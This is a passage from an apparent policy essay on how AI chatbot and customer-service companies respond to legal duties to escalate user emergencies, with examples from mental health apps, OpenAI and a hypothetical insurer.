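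Two mental health apps also withdrew. Ash, a therapy chatbot, blocked users in Illinois after the state banned AI therapy in August 2025. Ash was complying with a ban, so its withdrawal is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a duty to escalate. Woebot closed its app in June 2025, before either companion law was in force, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. The closure suggests that expensive requirements can end a service, and small companies would presumably withdraw first.

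Other companies have begun escalating emergencies without a statute requiring it. In September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued over his suicide, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress in a teenager. OpenAI also loosened its standard for referring users to the police, again without a legal duty to report. Lawsuits and bad publicity therefore seem able to change a company's behaviour, but mostly after someone has died.

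Predictions about the insurer, the clinic and the gas supplier have to rest on inference. American health insurers generally can't refuse customers because they are ill, so turning away risky people is less of a concern than it is with chatbots. Blanket warnings are much more likely. An insurer could quickly add "If this is an emergency, call 911" to every reply, and its lawyers might consider that sufficient. A regulator could easily detect this by asking the agent about a missing bill and checking whether the reply includes the warning.

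The insurer could also withdraw the agent. That might be an improvement if a well-staffed phone line replaced it, but the woman with the chest-pain message would be worse off with a web form that nobody reads until Monday. Legislators can reduce the incentive to withdraw agents by applying the duty to every channel that a company offers its customers for contacting it, whether software or a person answers.
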